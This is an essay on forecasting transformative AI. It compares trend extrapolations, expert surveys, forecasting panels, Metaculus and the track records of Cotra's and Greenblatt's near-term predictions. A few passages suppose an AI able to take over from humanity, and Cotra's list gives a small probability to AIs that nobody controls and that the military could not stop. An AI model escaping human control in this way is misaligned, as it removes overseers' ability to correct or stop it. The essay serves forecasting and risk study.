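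Figures from Anthropic, which Wiblin summarises, show the same difference. Claude's success rate on hard, open-ended programming tasks rose from 10% to about 75% in nine months. Anthropic also compared suggestions from Claude Mythos Preview with its researchers' past decisions about the direction of research. AIs judged Claude's suggestion better 64% of the time when the researchers thought they had made a mistake, but only 20% of the time when they thought they had chosen well.

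However, AI may not need excellent judgement to speed up research. Greenblatt notes that much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting work, so very fast engineers with mediocre judgement could still make a large difference. AI judgement also seems to be improving, based on METR's November ratings of how well AIs design evaluations.

Mathematics and large software projects show how far AI can get when its answers can be checked. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. It combined ideas from two branches of mathematics that few people had thought to connect. By November, AI had settled much more famous problems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and helped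 engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

These results make it hard to argue that AI only recombines what it has read. Ord found the May result impressive but pointed out that mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking and invent new fields, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. Since then AI has solved famous problems, but people had posed them. The results are strong evidence about AI's ability to do research where answers can be verified, but much weaker evidence about its ability to choose what to work on.

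### How quickly would people use it?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting organisations to change how they work are separate steps, and the last is usually slow. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where errors are dangerous, as in medicine.

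This argument concerns the delay after AI has a skill, so someone can accept it and still think that Automated Coder is likely in 2027. Ord argues that people confuse intelligence with capability. A new superintelligent AI might resemble a brilliant new graduate. It could be the best applicant for any entry-level job but a poor choice to run Apple, because it wouldn't know the company or have lived through a business cycle. Ord guesses that catching up with senior staff could take six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies could shorten the wait by pooling their experience and practising in simulations, but they couldn't learn from events that haven't happened yet.

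So far, people have been quick to buy AI. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, already more than $50 billion a year, grew at an annualised rate of 700% in the six months before July 2026, which would multiply it by eight in a year. That is very fast for a technology expected to spread over decades, though buying AI is easier than reorganising a company around it.

The freelance market shows early signs of reorganisation. *Work at the Frontier*, a November study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between types of work, that clients were asking for new combinations of skills, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. So clients were still hiring people for work that involves AI, although the total amount of work could have fallen. The study came out one day after Fable 5.2, so it was too early to show any effect of the 41.3% score.

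How much this delay matters depends on the milestone. AI research parity requires only that AI companies adopt their own products, which they do at once. An AI able to take over from humanity wouldn't need to be widely adopted first. But AI must be in use nearly everywhere before it can make half of all people permanently unemployable. Ord warns against presenting a forecast of what AI *could* do as a forecast of what *will* happen, and for this last milestone the two could be many years apart.

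### From one milestone to the next

A forecaster can model these delays in sequence, with the wait for each milestone starting once the previous one is reached. In this illustration, AI research parity has a constant 20% chance of arriving each year. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has a 30% chance each year, starting the year after parity, and a transformed economy has a 20% chance each year, starting the year after Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives.

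| Year | AI research parity | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Transformed economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 20% | 12% | 3% |
| 5 | 20% | 14% | 4% |
| 6 | 20% | 15% | 6% |
| 7 | 20% | 16% | 7% |
| **Cumulative after seven years** | **79%** | **54%** | **20%** |

The 6% in year 2 is the 20% chance that parity arrived in year 1 multiplied by the 30% chance of the next step. The probabilities for later milestones start lower and rise as the earlier milestones become more likely to have happened. If transformative AI means a transformed economy, the 20% for parity therefore overstates its yearly probability by a factor of almost three even in year 7.

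In this example, the median is year 4 for parity and year 7 for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, three years later. But the chance of reaching the second milestone within two years of parity is 51%, so the median wait between them is only two years. This happens because both distributions are skewed to the right, with a long tail of late dates. A long delay at either step makes the second milestone late, so its median is later than the sum of the two median waits.

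Greenblatt's own forecasts have the same feature. The medians for AI research parity and Top-Expert-Dominating AI are about 3.5 years apart, but Greenblatt's median wait between them is around 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035. Part of the difference comes from that condition, because if AI reaches parity early, the next step is probably also fast. Greenblatt would expect an even shorter wait if parity arrived in mid-2028.

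Physical work adds another step. Greenblatt's median is early 2031 for AI research parity and late 2034 for parity in everything needed to sustain the AI industry and win wars, including mining and manufacturing. Cotra's median is early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for parity in AI production alone. If these forecasts are skewed and correlated in the same way, each forecaster expects the typical wait between the two milestones to be shorter than the gap between the medians.

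The yearly probability of a later milestone can therefore jump when an earlier one arrives. In the table, the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI in year 2 is 6% when estimated at the start. That chance rises to 30% if parity arrives in year 1 and falls to zero if it doesn't. If the steps were correlated, the jump would be larger, because an early arrival would also be evidence that the next wait is short.

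## What do surveys and forecasting panels say?

Forecasters can also ask people for probabilities directly instead of extrapolating a trend. Answers from groups questioned since 2022 imply a yearly probability of transformative AI in the 2030s ranging from under 1% to more than 10%. Much of this spread comes from how the question was worded, who answered it and how the answers were combined.

### From three answers to a curve

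*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents had all published in one of six leading AI venues the year before.

For each milestone, respondents gave three points on a cumulative probability curve. Half said how many years it would take for the chance of reaching the milestone to be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within fixed numbers of years, which were 10, 20 and 40 for the main question.

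Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Its density is a skewed curve proportional to t^(k − 1) × e^(−t/θ), where t is the number of years from now and k and θ are chosen to fit that person's answers. Finally, they averaged the curves, so the group's cumulative probability for 2040, for example, is the mean of everyone's fitted probability for 2040. The yearly probabilities follow from the averaged curve.

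The respondents never state a yearly probability, so we have to calculate one from a curve fitted to their answers. If someone gives a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20, for example, we can fit three common types of curve to those two answers.

| Type of curve | 90% chance reached after | Yearly probability in year 1 | In year 5 | In year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 52 years | 1.0% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
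| Weibull | 48 years | 1.2% | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| Lognormal | 80 years | 0.3% | 3.4% | 2.6% |

The curves give similar probabilities for year 5, which is close to one of the answers, but differ by a factor of four for next year. A third answer helps with the distant years but hardly at all with the first one. The problem is worse for respondents who were asked about fixed years, because their earliest answer was for ten years ahead. The survey's figures for those respondents from 2024 to 2032 come entirely from the gamma curve.

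The gamma curve also can't represent some beliefs. Its yearly probability can only rise towards 1/θ, fall towards 1/θ, or stay there, so it can't fit someone like Kokotajlo, whose yearly probability rises and then falls. It also can't fit someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that transformative AI never happens, because the cumulative probability under a gamma curve always approaches 100%.

### Tasks or occupations?

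AI Impacts had run similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first, which 352 researchers answered (21% of those contacted). In all three surveys, AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The averages in this table are illustrative calculations from the published dates.

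| Survey | Every task: 10% and 50% dates | Average yearly probability between them | Every occupation: 10% and 50% dates | Average yearly probability between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 and 2061 | 1.6% | 2036 and 2138 | 0.6% |
| 2022 | 2029 and 2060 | 1.9% | 2050 and 2164 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 2027 and 2047 | 2.9% | 2037 and 2116 | 0.7% |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The forecast dates for the two should therefore be close together, with occupations earlier if anything. In the 2023 survey, however, the median date for occupations was 69 years later than the median date for tasks.

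Grace and colleagues don't know why the two groups' answers differ. The occupations group first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some people may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although both groups were told to consider only what is feasible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, makes the same mistake when it describes the occupations estimate as requiring economic deployment.

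The format in which people answer also affects their forecasts. For the tasks question, respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities reached 50% after 17 years, and those who gave probabilities for fixed years reached it after 34. Grace and colleagues had no evidence that either format was more accurate, so they weighted them equally.

Some of the survey's answers also seem inconsistent with each other. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median respondent gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Yet the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task, including AI research, by 2027. Part of the discrepancy arises because the first figure is a median and the second is a mean, which can be much higher when a few people give large probabilities. But the respondents probably did not have one clear picture of the future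 in mind when they answered both questions.

A yearly probability taken from this survey is uncertain by a factor of about four, even if AI researchers are good forecasters. Rewording the question changes the figure more than seven years of AI progress did. Comparing surveys that used the same wording is more informative. Between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations, so researchers came to expect faster progress, however they interpreted the questions.

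In early 2026, RAND's review still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The survey's answers predate reasoning models and most of the recent growth in AI's ability to do long tasks.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, was more thorough than a survey, which takes a researcher a few minutes to answer. It brought together 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. Over four months they made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers.

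The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the answers, so for long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This encourages careful thought, but it also rewards people for giving the answer they expect from others even when they privately disagree with it.

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median answers to a question about the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

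| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only five AI experts answered this question, so the bottom row is weak evidence of what the field believes. Another question asked when a single AI would pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to detect that it was an AI. The median answer was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. Superforecasters gave lower estimates than experts on most of the tournament's questions, and the difference was largest on questions about AI.

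As participants discussed their forecasts during the tournament, the spread of the AI experts' median dates for the four tests grew by 35%, while the spread of the superforecasters' dates shrank by 38%.

A questionnaire after the tournament gave much lower figures. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster also gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The AI experts gave 15% and 5% for the same two growth questions. Both pairs of answers are inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The 2070 question called this growth "transformative AI" and the 2100 question asked only about growth, which was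 apparently enough to triple the experts' estimate. The questionnaire had no prizes or teamwork, so people probably gave it less thought than the tournament.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel, LEAP, that answers new questions every month. It includes computer scientists, economists, people from industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's most recent forecast dates for AGI, given in April and May 2026. Later rounds of questions covered catastrophes and cybercrime (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*) and the benefits of AI (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*).

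AGI here means a commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much as a person. The panel's experts gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such an AI exists. Assuming that happens, they gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

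It's easy to read 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI, but it is the median only *if* the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. Multiplying by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The date with a 50% chance is therefore in the late 2050s. (This is an approximation, because the median answers to two questions needn't combine into any one person's view.)

The panel's vote also decides whether the event has happened. If AGI arrives and half the panel takes five years to accept it, a correct forecast will give a date five years after the technology arrived. Questions about what a panel will think can also confuse the people reporting the results. In its first report, the institute described a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what *percentage of panel members* would say that progress had been rapid. Someone could answer 23% while being certain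 that progress would be slow, if they expected about a quarter of their colleagues to misjudge it. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed the wording.

Another question in the spring wave comes closer to transformative AI as defined by its effects. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity, 24% with agriculture, and 11% with the rise of humans. The last two add up to about a 35% chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's, but the median expert gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. Some of the gap may exist because the first figure is a mean and the second is a median. Experts might also think that AI could transform the world before it meets the panel's demanding definition of AGI.

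### Metaculus

Anyone can enter forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines them into a continuously updated community estimate. In mid to late 2026, its median date for the first general AI was November 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters. The middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. A separate question about "weakly general" AI had a median of September 2027.

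These dates are far earlier than the panel's, even though Hadshar describes the criteria for general AI as stricter than the tournament's four tests. In October 2022, when the tournament closed, Metaculus had a median of 2040 for general AI, compared with the superforecasters' 2060 for the four tests.

Most of the change since then had happened by early 2025, when Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 and a middle half running from October 2026 to April 2038. The median is now about seven months later, and the middle half has narrowed from eleven and a half years to eight and a half. The early end of that range had to move later because October 2026 was getting close and no general AI had appeared.

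The Metaculus median may also have been less stable in 2026 than these two snapshots suggest. On 4 September, a reader commenting on a post by the AI Futures Project (2026) put it at February 2033. The reader may have been looking at a different question, or the estimate may have moved within a few months. It seems safest to treat the median as somewhere between late 2030 and early 2033.

This table converts the published probabilities into illustrative yearly figures, using the November 2030 median for Metaculus.

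| Group | Event | Period | Average yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 2031–2050 | 1.1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 2031–2050 | 2.8% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2026–2039 | 1.6% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI's impact at least matches agriculture's | 2026–2040 | 2.9% |
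| Metaculus, 2026 | General AI is announced | March 2028 – November 2030 | 14% |
| Metaculus, 2026 | General AI is announced | November 2030 – October 2036 | 11% |

### Who answers?

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, join a forecasting site to discuss it, or fill in a questionnaire about it, so they can be overrepresented in surveys and forecasting panels. An influential survey from 2012 and 2013 had this problem. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of the survey's 170 respondents were among the most cited AI researchers, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. Most AI researchers at the time worked on narrower problems.

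AI Impacts tried to avoid this by contacting everyone who had published in the six venues, describing the subject only vaguely and offering $50, but only 15% replied. Grace and colleagues checked whether the others would have answered differently and found no sign of a large difference. But even a representative sample of AI researchers may not forecast well. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than the rest did, and it isn't obvious which group knows more about the subject.

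Leaders of AI companies know things that outsiders don't, but they have reasons to sound confident. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that leaders' forecasts should count as weak evidence because their incentives are so strong, however clever the leaders are. RAND's review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies they make forecasts about.

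Incentives seem to matter less below the level of company leaders. When the panel launched, Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic gap between industry and other experts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), an early wave, included 57 industry professionals among its 277 experts, enough to reveal a large difference. However, panel members aren't raising money from investors when they answer, so this is weak evidence about chief executives. Discounting leaders' forecasts because of their motives could also be a mistake, since Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that leaders were only slightly too optimistic about the past 18 months.

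Readers can no longer assume that superforecasters expect advanced AI later than experts do. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected it 14 years later than the experts did, but on the 2026 panel they expected AGI three years earlier than the experts did. The questions and most of the people were different, so these results don't measure how far either group's views have moved.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

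The combined forecast from a survey or panel depends on how the individual answers are averaged. Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AI a constant 20% chance each year and another gives it 1%. The first reaches a 50% chance after about 3 years and the second after about 69, so the average of their median dates is 36 years away. If we average their cumulative probabilities instead, the combined probability passes 50% in the eleventh year.

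Averaging probabilities is usually better than averaging dates because it keeps both possibilities, as when the AI Futures Project mixes its anchors. A few extreme answers can also distort an average date. Some of AI Impacts' respondents wrote "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. One such answer among the 1,714 people who answered the tasks question would add about 58,000 years to the average date. It would hardly affect the averaged probabilities, which would be almost the same if "never" were recorded as a billion years.

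The combined curve's yearly probability starts at 10.5%, halfway between the two forecasters' probabilities. It falls to 3.4% by the tenth year, because nine years without transformative AI would be strong evidence for the second forecaster's lower probability. Averaging the two forecasters' yearly probabilities would ignore that evidence and give 10.5% every year.

Ord recommends this kind of mixture in the Forethought essay. He suggests that a reasonable choice would be to combine the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a researcher with much later dates. The combined distribution is broader than any of the three.

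The tournament and the panel mostly report medians, which can hide a minority with short timelines. If eight forecasters give 1% for next year and two give 40%, the median is 1% and the mean is 8.8%. A reader who thinks each of the ten is equally likely to be right should use the mean. The AI Impacts survey averages probabilities. This is probably one reason why its estimate was a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027, while the tournament's experts gave a 3% chance of AGI by 2030.

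### Do the panels confirm the trends?

The RAND review notes that surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. These methods are not very independent, which weakens the review's argument that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. The panel's members answer questions about METR's time horizons, so they have seen the chart that forecasters extrapolate. In the 2022 tournament, teams cited other people's forecasts as reasons for their own, and some discounted Metaculus because they thought it was biased towards early dates.

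Individual forecasters also tend to revise their forecasts in the same direction at the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracked a group of them and found that only one moved to an earlier date during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier, presumably because they were all reacting to the same new models. Agreement between a panel and an extrapolation therefore adds little confidence, as with the AI Futures Project's three anchors.

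Current forecasts disagree. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast gives a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows down. That is at least twenty times the 1.6% a year implied by the LEAP experts' answers. The LEAP panel's definition of AGI requires less ability than Top-Expert-Dominating AI, but it adds conditions on cost, availability and the panel's own agreement. The panel also answered six months earlier, before METR's investigation of Anthropic, and its figures allow for a deliberate slowdown. These differences probably explain only part of the gap.

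Another of the panel's answers suggests a further explanation. The best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the spring wave began. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, doubling about every seven months, in line with METR's long-run trend. But the experts' median date for an 8-hour horizon was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes only 1.2 doublings, so if they meant the end of 2030, they expected each doubling after 2026 to take more than three years. The superforecasters' median date of 2028 implied about 20 months per doubling.

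Experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, or may have doubted that METR would keep measuring. It seems more likely that many extended the trend for a few months and then relied on a general sense that things take time. If so, their AGI dates reflect the same habit, and differ from the AI Futures Project's partly because the two groups disagree about how far to extrapolate the trend.

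Experts also disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that this disagreement, rather than disagreement about how fast AI would improve, explained most of the difference between experts' economic forecasts. A survey that collects only predicted dates for a transformed economy cannot separate the two.

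Conditional questions would show which part of a forecast comes from the trend and which from judgement. A panel could estimate the chance of AGI within two years if AIs reach a one-month time horizon, and then the chance of a transformed economy within ten years if AGI arrives. A forecaster could combine those answers with an extrapolated date for the one-month horizon. RAND's review also recommends conditional questions, mainly so that governments can see how their choices would change a forecast. AI may eventually make it practical to ask many such questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers don't yet know how well they do on conditional ones.

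## How have forecasters' near-term numbers held up?

Several forecasters have published numbers for 2025 to 2028, and some of those dates have passed, so some of the forecasts can now be checked. Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt are the most useful to follow because both gave probabilities for automated AI research, explained them, and revised them publicly in 2026.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

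In mid-January 2026, in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave the chances of four extreme events by the end of the year:

- near-full automation of AI research: 10%
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: 5%
- self-sufficient AI: 2.5%
- AIs that nobody controls and that even the US military could not stop: 0.5%

The 10% did not come from a trend. Cotra thought that if an AI company fired all its human technical staff in January, its progress would more or less stop. For the milestone to happen, firing them in December would have to slow the leading company by less than a quarter. The next two figures extend the same scenario, in which AI automates research by the middle of 2026 and quickly improves itself until it beats the top experts in every field. It then works out how to run industry with the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots that companies produce, or with other existing machines.

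Assuming each milestone requires the one before it, Cotra's forecasts imply a 50% chance that if AI research is automated in 2026, Top-Expert-Dominating AI will follow by the end of that year. Greenblatt's median estimate of the wait between similar milestones is 1.75 years. A shorter wait makes sense in Cotra's case, because AI research would be automated as early as 2026 only if progress were already very fast.

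Cotra also gave median forecasts for some quantities that already had a trend. METR's 50% time horizon would rise from under 5 hours to 24 hours, with a 60% chance of being between 15 and 40 hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would rise from 154 to 169. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would rise from $30.5 billion to $110 billion.

Cotra raised the time-horizon forecast after about seven weeks. The long-run trend had pointed to a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra had added only a few more in case the recent, faster trend continued. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. In March, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the true horizon would probably pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

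She kept her 10% estimate for automated research. Other forecasters, including some who usually expect AI sooner than she does, had told her it was a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 it seemed about right again. Because seven weeks had passed, keeping the same number for the same deadline was a small increase. Her main reason was that, for the first time, she saw no solid trend that would rule out automation soon, though this is weaker evidence than a trend that points to it. She still expected research judgement and creativity to hold AI back, and thought automation much more likely over the next three to five years than in 2026.

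### Ten tasks, scored in August

Cotra also named ten tasks in January. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five of them by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. In August, before the year was over, she scored these forecasts in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AIs, Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

| Field | Task given 80% | By mid-August | Task given 20% | By mid-August |
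|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film good enough for a festival | Not done, but possible by December |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
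| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper good enough for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

The last result is ambiguous. AIs had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, but several people told Cotra that AIs couldn't explain such work well enough to write the paper. The AI Fable thought the birthday party had probably happened somewhere without anyone publishing it. The other AI, Sol, thought it probably hadn't happened, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view.

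Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. A rough count agrees. Her probabilities imply that AI would manage five of the ten tasks by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if they came at an even pace, and the table has about four. But one extra task is weak evidence. Even if the probabilities were exactly right and the tasks independent, the final count would typically miss five by one or more. (Both figures are illustrative calculations.)

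She did not think she should mechanically raise her probabilities for the extreme events to match. She had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI, and people she respected had told her in January that her task forecasts were probably a little too optimistic. She also restated the first extreme event as AI research parity, which she expected at about the same time as near-full automation. She still thought an intelligence explosion could come in 2026.

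As of early December, none of the four extreme events is publicly known to have happened. If the 10% probability had been spread evenly over the year, less than 1% would be left for the remaining weeks.

Her revenue median now looks too low. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion by July. The ECI forecast may have been slightly too high, since the AI Futures Project put the best score at 161 in August, and a steady rise to the forecast 169 would have reached 163 by then.

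### Greenblatt's reversal

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt put the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 25%. Greenblatt thought AI might reach an 8-hour time horizon by that summer, but GPT-5, released in August, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt then cut the probability to about 15%, expecting horizons to double every 170 days for the next two years. Most ways of automating research before 2028 now seemed to need a breakthrough that broke the trend. Greenblatt later raised the probability to just under 30%.

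That forecast soon looked too slow. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-5's horizon was about 3.5 hours, so doubling every 170 days would have given about 7.5 hours by the release of Opus 4.6. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but the interval was so wide that measurement error could explain the gap in this one result.

Greenblatt gave other reasons too in the spring 2026 post for Redwood Research. Several models in a row had been better than expected. Developers seemed likely to train models with much more computing power in 2026. Better *scaffolding*, the software that lets an AI plan, divide up and check its work, was also helping more than Greenblatt had expected. The largest error was about software tasks that an AI can easily check for itself. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on these to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but now estimated that they were around 20 times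 as long.

Some of this came from Greenblatt's own tests, two of which were software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. After an hour or two of written guidance, the AIs completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth. The code was poor, and the AIs needed reminders to keep going and clean up their work. On a hard AI research task, they made much less progress, equal to between a few days and a bit over a week of a strong professional's work. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were bad at choosing which ideas to pursue.

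A reader of the post's forum copy questioned whether the software results showed long time horizons. A large team of people could perhaps do the same projects even if each person worked for only a few days, knew little about the whole, and fixed one failing test at a time. On that view, the AIs' horizon is a few days, and the projects are easy to divide. Greenblatt agreed that this was reasonably likely, but replied that a horizon of about a week, measured that way, could already speed up AI research a lot. The reply is fair, but it means that completing months of software work doesn't show that AI can handle months of work that can't be divided.

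### Greenblatt's figures year by year

An AI-written summary of the post, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines* (2026), lists Greenblatt's cumulative probabilities for AI research parity. The yearly probabilities are calculated from them.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative probability by the end of the year | 7% | 19% | 30% |
| Yearly probability | 7% | 13% | 14% |

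The first yearly figure covers only about nine months, and would be about 9% for a full year. Greenblatt's post confirms the 30% and puts full automation slightly lower, at perhaps 26%. The 7% and 19% need more caution, because the summary gets other things wrong. It puts the median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI in mid-2032, whereas Greenblatt's own account puts it about 3.5 years after the parity median of early 2031. It also gives Automated Coder a later median than parity, though a reader of the post noticed that Automated Coder was more likely than parity in every year shown.

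If the figures are right, Greenblatt's yearly probability hardly changes after 2026. Rising from 30% at the end of 2028 to 50% in early 2031 also implies a probability of about 14% a year. The yearly probability rises much more steeply in the threshold models described earlier, because they assume the forecaster knows fairly well where the threshold is.

Cotra's and Greenblatt's estimates were close. Cotra gave 10% for near-full automation in 2026, and Greenblatt's 26% by the end of 2028 averages a little over 10% a year. Others gave much higher estimates. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that there was a better than 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028, which is almost 30% a year. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but he said he reached this conclusion reluctantly from public information.

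Greenblatt warned that these numbers were unstable, and had moved towards later dates in the week before publishing them. Going from 25% to 15% to 28% is a small amount of movement for a forecast that must eventually reach 0% or 100%, and no movement at all would be more suspicious. If a coherent forecaster starts at a probability p, the squares of all later changes add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the outcome is clear. Starting from 25%, that total is 0.19. The squares of Greenblatt's two changes add up to about 0.03, or 14% of that total, with almost a third of the four years gone.

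### Did other forecasters do better?

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and AI experts somewhat less. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that level by July. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but still predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

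Company leaders were the main group to overestimate how fast AI would progress, and only slightly. Todd suggests that anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also underestimated AI progress on the questions that have resolved so far. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's later scoring, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

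The results for 2025 alone were more mixed. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people had forecast that year's progress. Most had some experience with AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | When people answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, where 1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
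| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

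The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of three and underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date figure for OpenAI in the survey. But even from the correct starting point of $6.4 billion, the tripling many people expected would have produced only about $19 billion.

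Cotra came third in this survey but still overestimated nearly every benchmark for 2025. She forecast revenue of $17 billion. For 2026, she was too pessimistic about software and mathematics. Greenblatt also expected too much progress at the start of 2025 and too little by that August. A forecaster who lowered their 2026 predictions to correct for overestimating 2025 would have made them less accurate.

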